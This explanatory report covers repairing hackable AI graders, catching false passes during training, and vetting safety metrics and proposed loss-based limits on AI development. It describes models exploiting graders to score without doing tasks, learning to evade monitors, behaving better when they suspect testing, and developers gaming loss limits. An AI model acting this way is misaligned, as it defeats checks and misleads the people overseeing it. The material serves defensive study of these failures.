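Repairing a hackable task requires adding a test that the exploit fails and checking that the true fix passes it. When Rajan had an AI model write such tests, 61.9% of those with a clear result also failed the true fix, so they would have rejected correct code. An AI judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the new tests on both the exploits and the true fixes, only one task was. Using both checks, Rajan later produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data.

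Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, audited and repaired graders on a larger scale. Their 1,860 tasks came from five benchmarks in which an AI agent uses a computer's command line. Three leading models tried to get full marks without doing the task or seeing the grader's code. An AI judge, with human auditing, confirmed at least one exploit in 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, 47 of 89 tasks had a confirmed exploit.

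Their repair procedure is automatic:

1. The system moves the grader to a separate environment and copies over only the files that the task is supposed to produce, so that an agent can't tamper with the grader directly.
2. An attacker model reads the grader's code and looks for a way to get full marks without doing the task.
3. If it succeeds, a second model proposes a change to the grader, to the agent's environment or to the list of files that the system copies.
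4. The system accepts the change only if a reviewer finds that the task still means the same thing, known honest solutions still pass, and a fresh model can still solve the task from the original instructions.
5. The attacker tries again on the repaired version, until it fails or the budget runs out.

Relatively weak models repaired the tasks, and stronger models then attacked the repaired versions. The table shows success rates per attempt on 102 Terminal Bench tasks before and after repair.

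| Model | Attacks without the grader's code | Attacks with the grader's code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |

The repairs blocked most attacks by models that couldn't see the grader and hardly affected honest work. They were much less effective against a model that could read the grader's code. A model in training doesn't normally see this code, but it can learn a lot about the grader from thousands of scores, so its chances of a successful attack may lie between the two columns.

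Repeating the attack after every repair worked better than making a single repair. Zeng and colleagues also tried collecting up to 15 successful attacks on each task before repairing the grader once, with the same checks on honest solutions. When Claude Opus 5 had the grader's code, its attacks succeeded in 83.3% of attempts after the single repair, compared with 63.1% after the repeated procedure.

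### What an audit misses

An auditor makes a few attempts at each task, while training may make hundreds. Across three sets of tasks, Claude Opus 5 could exploit 295 tasks without help before they were repaired. After the repairs, it failed to exploit 201 of them in three attempts each. But if an exploit works one time in ten, three attempts would have a 73% chance of missing it, while a training step with 16 answers would have an 81% chance of finding it.

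Attackers also look for shortcuts, so they can overlook a grader that is too lenient. Rajan tested for this by corrupting correct answers to scientific tasks in known ways and checking whether the graders rejected them. Five of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong answers, and none of the attacks had exploited these five. The test needs no AI model, so it adds little to the cost of an audit. Attacks also can't reveal a grader that is too strict, a fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where tests rejected working code. To find that fault, a developer has to run several different correct solutions.

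The share of hackable tasks doesn't show how often models exploit them. Rajan examined 1,344 passing results on the DeepSWE leaderboard and confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing results on the same benchmark. The audits used different models and standards of proof, and Rajan's figure is a lower bound, but the gap is so wide that nobody yet has a reliable estimate. The effect on training is also uncertain. Rajan cites one experiment in which training on leaky tests changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points.

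Cost is a weaker excuse for skipping an audit than it used to be. Rajan's checks on the 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks cost about $14 in AI model fees. Expert review of the same tasks would cost far more, but a developer could pay experts to check a small random sample and estimate how often the AI reviewers are wrong.

### Spending a limited audit budget during training

An audit before training can't anticipate everything the model will try, so developers may also want to check answers during training. A strong check, such as a much larger set of tests, may take too much computation to run on every answer. Li and colleagues studied how to use a limited number of these strong checks to catch *false passes*, answers that pass the weaker check used on every answer without solving the problem.

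Li and colleagues' training method compares each answer with the others for the same prompt. If only one answer in 16 passes, training pushes the model towards it with a strength of 3.75 on the method's scale, compared with 0.56 for each passing answer if 12 pass. An undetected false pass therefore does the most damage when few other answers pass, so Li and colleagues check those sets of answers first.

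The score for a false pass matters too. Suppose four of 16 answers pass, all of them falsely, and the score is 3.5 for passing and 0.5 for failing. If the developer lowers the four scores to 0.5, all 16 answers have the same score and the model learns nothing from them. But Li and colleagues give a false pass −2.5, as far below the failing score as a pass is above it, so training moves the model away from those answers instead of toward them.

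They tested this on the programming problems, with a budget that covered about a third of passing answers. Each rule in the table used the same penalty, and they ran each audit rule three times.

| Answers checked | False passes in the last ten of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% of all answers |
| Single passing answers, at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups, at random | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | Close to zero |

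Checking the groups with the fewest passes also took about half as many checks as either random method, because there were fewer passing answers to check once false passes had become rare. On a second task, a set of arithmetic puzzles, this method came within about two percentage points of the accuracy of checking every passing answer, with 28% as many checks.

On the programming problems, checking 20% of passing answers was enough, but the method failed at 10%, with false passes making up 40% of answers in one run and 45% in another. A developer who can make only a few checks might do better to repair the grader first.

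When the model was trained with random checks on whole groups, 49–62% of its answers to new programming problems were false passes, compared with at most 0.3% when it was trained with the targeted checks. Both versions solved about the same share of the problems, so a developer has to count false passes directly to see the difference.

The experiments used small models and short training runs, and training had already produced many false passes before the checks began. In both tasks the strong check was easy to run and assumed to be reliable. Once its verdicts affect the reward, the strong check also becomes an optimisation target, and training will push the model towards answers with any errors it misses. The developer therefore still needs a measure that is held out of training.

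## Vetting the measures used to monitor AI systems and AI progress

Once an AI system is in use, its developer can rarely compare what it does with a known right answer, so people judge its safety from indirect figures, such as the number of reported incidents. Some developers also want to use a measure of AI progress to decide when the whole industry should slow down. Both kinds of figure can become targets that people want to keep low, which they can do by reporting less or by making a model look weaker than it is.

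### Incidents, alarms and complaints

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that carries out a million tasks a month for customers, such as booking travel and paying invoices. The company counts incidents reported by staff, alarms from a *monitor* (a program or second model that flags suspicious actions) and user complaints. These measures are cheap, quick and simple, but they are easy to manipulate, and each can fall without the agent becoming safer.

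| Measure | Why it might fall without any gain in safety | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | Staff report less, or managers narrow the definition | Compare the reports with a second source |
| Alarms | Someone makes the monitor less sensitive | Plant harmful actions and count how many it catches |
| User complaints | The form is hard to find, or unhappy users leave | Contact a random sample of users |

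The same measures can rise because the company is paying more attention. Simplifying the reporting form would probably bring in more reports, so a manager whose bonus depends on having few incidents has a reason not to do it.

The company can check whether a fall in reported incidents reflects better safety or worse reporting by comparing two sources that find incidents independently. Suppose staff report 60 incidents in a quarter, the monitor finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. Staff reported 40% of the incidents the monitor found. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total was about 150. In the next quarter, staff report 40, the monitor finds 50, and only 10 are on both lists, which puts the total at about 200. The estimated number of incidents rose by a third even though staff reports fell by a third. These estimates are rough because the overlaps are small, and they will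 be too low if both sources tend to notice the same obvious incidents.

Official guidance and law deal with part of this problem. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends that organisations reassess their metrics regularly, involve people who didn't build the system, and document the risks they can't measure. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to actively collect performance data throughout a system's life. They will also have to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them, but only if they find a causal link between their system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider that investigates less may therefore have fewer incidents to report, and would rank higher if a regulator treated fewer reports as a sign of safety.

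Alarm rates are harder to interpret than incident counts. Suppose the agent takes a million actions in a month, 100 of which are harmful, and the company can choose between two settings for its monitor.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 90 | 50 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 500 |
| Total alarms | 5,090 | 550 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.8% | 9.1% |

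Switching to the strict setting cuts alarms by 89%, but the agent behaves as before and the monitor misses 50 harmful actions instead of 10. The strict setting could still be the right choice if staff have time to check only 600 alarms, picked at random. They would find all 50 harmful actions it flags, compared with about 11 under the sensitive setting. The company should therefore track how many harmful actions its staff find and the share of planted harmful actions that the monitor flags. If it flags 180 of 200 planted actions, the true share for actions of that kind is probably between 85% and 93%. Training a model against its own monitor can make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to avoid setting off the alarm instead of avoiding the behaviour.

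Complaints are a poor measure of harm that users don't notice or don't mind. The flattery that OpenAI trained into GPT-4o in April 2025 pleased many of the people it misled. Complaints also leave out harm to non-users, such as a hotel that receives hundreds of false bookings.

A random audit of the agent's work avoids these gaps, but it needs to be large if the harm is rare. If reviewers check 1,000 tasks and find nothing wrong, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 tasks a month.

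### A proposed limit based on pretraining loss

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on AI developers to slow down together, which raised the question of how to measure their speed. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before later training.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". Averaging over all the tokens in a text gives

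loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

where *N* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 40%, their losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.92, for an average of 1.00. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

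In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from simple training in prediction. Tests of particular skills go out of date as models master them. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German account of Pachocki's proposal, Pachocki considers loss a measure that has stayed the same for years and has reliably indicated new abilities. Developers can also measure it before they begin reinforcement learning.

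OpenAI published the loss of its models on a fixed set of its internal code. The third column below converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave the correct token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
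| A more recent model | About 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, of an unknown kind |

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. The next limit would then have its own milestone.

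Pachocki concedes four difficulties:

- **Comparability.** Developers measure loss on their own data, so nobody can put their figures side by side.
- **No link to particular tasks.** A loss of 0.70 doesn't tell anyone what a model can do.
- **Later advances.** Step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their pretraining loss.
- **An unknown floor.** Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss can't fall to zero, but nobody knows how low it can go. If the floor were 0.65, a fall from 0.76 to 0.73 would remove 27% of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove only 7%.

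### Loss per token and loss per byte

Differences in how developers divide text into tokens can reverse the ranking of two models. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A model that reads text in shorter pieces makes more predictions, each of which tends to be easier.

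| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4 | 3 |
| Tokens in the text | 300 | 400 |
| Loss per token | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Total loss | 300 | 320 |
| Loss per byte | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Developer B's model seems better on loss per token, but developer A's model predicts the text as a whole better. A loss limit of 0.9 per token would stop B and let A continue.

On the day OpenAI published the proposal, David Manheim, whose criteria this reference follows, pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A simple comparison of loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that they hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy. Manheim's objection was partly about manners, since people who want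 a common rule shouldn't leave their competitors to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair.

The adjustment is easy if everyone uses the same text. An independent body could collect text written after the models' training data ended, have each developer's model predict it, and divide the total loss by the number of bytes. The body should keep the text secret until the measurement, so that nobody can prepare a model to do badly on it. The mix of code and prose still matters, because a model that specialises in one of them will have a lower loss on that part.

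The same problem may affect comparisons between one company's models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that OpenAI's published series may not correct for a change in how the company split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5% longer, a model that predicted text as well as before would have a 5% higher loss per token.

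### Equal loss and unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss doesn't reflect improvements from reinforcement learning.

Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The figures come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The two companies measure loss on different data, so losses are comparable only within each company.

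| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss tends to indicate a model's minimum capability but not its maximum.

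Across the ten Claude models for which 机器之心 gives both figures, the correlation between loss and capability is −0.98. Most of that comes from the wide gap between the three older models and the seven from 2026, which were better on both measures. The correlation alone doesn't show what would happen if developers had to hold loss steady but could improve everything else.

Pachocki had already conceded that loss doesn't capture later advances, and he also wanted limits based on "other measurements". The disagreement is therefore narrower than the headlines suggest. Both companies think loss is worth tracking, but Kaplan doubts it should be the main figure used to stop a developer from going further.

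### How developers could raise their loss

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily get round the limit. A developer usually wants a low loss, but under a limit it would gain by making its loss look higher than it needs to be. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways to do this without weakening the finished model, such as:

- changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining;
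- training for an additional goal besides predicting the next token;
- using a different method of generating text, such as diffusion;
- leaving the format of the test data unlike that of the training data.

None of these needs to be fraudulent, and some might have a legitimate purpose. They also lose the developer little revenue, because customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. By contrast, a developer that wanted to lower its score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about the one it had.

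Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, give a cruder example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, its loss is infinite on any text that contains one. An auditor would notice that immediately, but a subtler version could be enough to make the model look less capable than it is. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the developer trains the model to give those tokens a probability of *e*⁻¹⁰⁰. Each then has a loss of 100, which adds about 0.1 to the average. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would appear to have a loss of 0.80.

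Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch much of this gaming by reading the training code and data, and by giving the model a little extra training to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. They are less sure about cases where nobody can say what counts as gaming, such as a change in how the developer divides text into tokens.

Manheim is less worried by this objection than Kaplan is. In the comments on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman called perplexity "very Goodhartable". Manheim replied that it was probably harder to game than most other plausible metrics, although a developer could game it quite easily by deliberately sabotaging its results on a particular dataset. So far, developers have had good reason to lower their loss, so they have probably reported it honestly. The published figures are little guide to how developers would behave once a low loss could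 stop a project.

### Whether a limit would make AI safer

Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, any of which may reward the wrong behaviour, and has linked some recent incidents to faulty ones.

To support the objection, Kaplan published the results of automated audits of four models that went through later training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining therefore behaved better.

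This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly acknowledges. The comparison covers only four models, and Fable 5.2, which had the best score, was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, its score may be misleading. The comparison also doesn't test the situation Kaplan worries about, in which a developer gives a smaller model much more reinforcement learning to make up for the limit.

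Pachocki also has reason to worry about pretraining, because OpenAI found that as models' loss falls, they can complete more tasks without writing down their reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor them by reading it. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will also improve. Neither company has published an experiment that compares the two risks at the same level of capability, so it isn't clear whether limiting pretraining alone would make the resulting models safer or more dangerous.

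### How much a limit would slow progress

A limit set at a pretraining loss of 0.70 could take effect very soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, or seven times as fast. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that at the recent rate, or almost a year and a half after at the earlier rate.

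The evidence that loss is falling faster comes from 13 models, only some of them from 2026. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test data are limited. Ord is also concerned that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code faster than on other text. According to 机器之心, METR found that capability scores haven't accelerated by nearly as much as loss, so a given fall in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability.

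Even a perfectly enforced limit wouldn't stop progress, because developers could keep improving their models after pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would remain, using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026:

1. Ivanov measured each model's loss on new text, adjusted so that different ways of dividing it into tokens didn't matter.
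2. Ivanov then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and its release date. It explained 90% of the variation in scores.
3. In this formula, the effect of the release date shows how fast scores rise among models with the same loss. The answer was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0.
4. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast.

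If this pattern held under a limit, the best models would gain about 14 points in two years instead of 27. The confidence interval for the 52% figure runs from 35% to 75%. The choice of test text made little difference, which reduces the concern about measuring loss only on code.

Ivanov warns that the estimate may not apply to the leading companies. It probably also overstates how effective a limit would be. Developers in Ivanov's data could improve both pretraining and later training. Under a limit, developers would have good reason to move staff and computing power to later training, which the limit doesn't cover, and this would speed up progress there.

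Research on pretraining could also continue during the limit, even if nobody used the results. If developers kept finding improvements at the 2026 rate during a year-long limit of 0.70, the first model trained after the limit ended might have a loss of about 0.54. Larsen and colleagues call this stored-up progress an *overhang* and warn that someone could steal or leak it. They point out that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates some overhang.

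They still support the proposal. They think it would gain time, that developers could improve the rule as people found ways round it, and that the main objections show it is incomplete rather than harmful. But they want an independent third party to decide whether a developer has crossed the limit, which Pachocki's post doesn't provide for. They would also prefer to restrict pretraining research. Manheim agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is insufficient, and would start with a complete halt to training until developers had agreed on rules.

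### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures:

- the capability of the finished model, on an index such as Epoch's;
- the model's ability to evade monitoring;
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people are still involved.

Independent evaluators working inside each company would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. Kaplan also supports Amodei's proposal that developers wait a set number of days after training a leading model before using it for AI research.

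The capability index deals with the first objection, because it covers everything a model learned in training. But according to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the research organisation that created the index, Anthropic's version draws mostly on internal tests and isn't directly comparable with the public scores. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in their public one. A shared limit would therefore need a common set of tests and an independent body to run them.

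Individual tests also become less useful as models approach the highest achievable score. The newsletter Understanding AI traces the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020. GPT-3, the best model at the time, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. An index can add new tests as old ones become less useful, but someone has to keep writing them and vetting their graders.

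The other two measures are closer to what people fear, but harder to define. If AI writes 90% of a company's code, the company's research could be moving several times faster, or its staff could now be spending their time checking code instead of writing it. The company could better estimate how much AI speeds up its research by giving similar projects to teams with and without the latest model and comparing how long they take. Anthropic and OpenAI could each run such trials, but their results would be hard to compare unless they agreed on the projects.

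### Training compute as a threshold

Lawmakers already use another measure of AI development, the number of calculations needed to train a model. Developers can estimate this before training begins, and a common formula is 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) × the number of tokens in the training data. For example, a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ calculations.

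Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), proposed six criteria for a measure that decides which models regulators should examine. It should:

- track risk;
- be easy to measure;
- be difficult to circumvent;
- be available before development and deployment;
- allow outsiders to verify it;
- track the developer's costs, so that the rules fall on companies that can afford to comply.

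"Training Compute Thresholds" (Heim and Koessler, 2024) concludes that training compute is the most suitable measure available for identifying AI models that need closer scrutiny. Because compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, the paper recommends that regulators use it only as an initial filter, and that it not determine by itself what a developer must do to make a model safe.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its number of users, and can change the threshold as technology improves. The count includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data as well as pretraining, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by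 moving work out of pretraining.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their training compute thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic revealed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with less compute than this, and many with far less. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. Since June, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, a tenth of the level in the two state laws.

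This happens because, as Epoch AI notes, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If training became three times as efficient every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ calculations today would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A fixed compute threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch, even if nobody tried to evade it. Loss doesn't have this problem, since more efficient training lowers it. That is one reason a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considered loss a better basis for pacing than compute alone.

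### Comparing the three measures

Which measure to use depends partly on the consequences of its errors. If a compute threshold flags a harmless model, its developer must fill in some forms and perhaps pay for an evaluation. If it misses a dangerous one, a regulator with powers like the Commission's can still designate the model separately. Errors are more serious when a measure is used to limit development, because they could halt useful work or let a dangerous project continue with apparent approval.

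Regulators can therefore, it seems, use compute to decide whom to examine, provided that they update the threshold. Developers can use loss during pretraining as a warning that a model may be unusually capable. Neither measure is valid enough to be the only basis for a limit. Capability tests come closer, but their results arrive only once the model exists and someone could steal or misuse it. A developer that waits for them to decide whether to stop has already taken part of the risk. The table compares the three measures on Manheim's seven criteria, assuming that an independent evaluator has access to each company.

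| Criterion | Pretraining loss | Training compute | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low | Very low | High, because tests need replacing |
| Availability | Developers have it but rarely publish it | Developers have it, and outsiders can estimate it | Anyone can test released models; others require access |
| Immediacy | During pretraining | Before training starts | Mostly after training |
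| Simplicity | One number, but hard to relate to abilities | Easy to state, though people may dispute what counts | Single tests are clear; a combined index is less so |
| Fairness | Poor per token, better per byte on shared text | Favours developers with more efficient methods | Depends on the choice of tests and how evaluators run them |
| Trust | Needs an auditor who can read the training code | Records of chip use allow some outside checks | Needs a tester that competitors accept |
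| Non-corruptibility | Developers can raise it at little cost | Hard to hide for large projects, but efficiency gains lower it | Developers can hide abilities, at some risk to sales or reputation |
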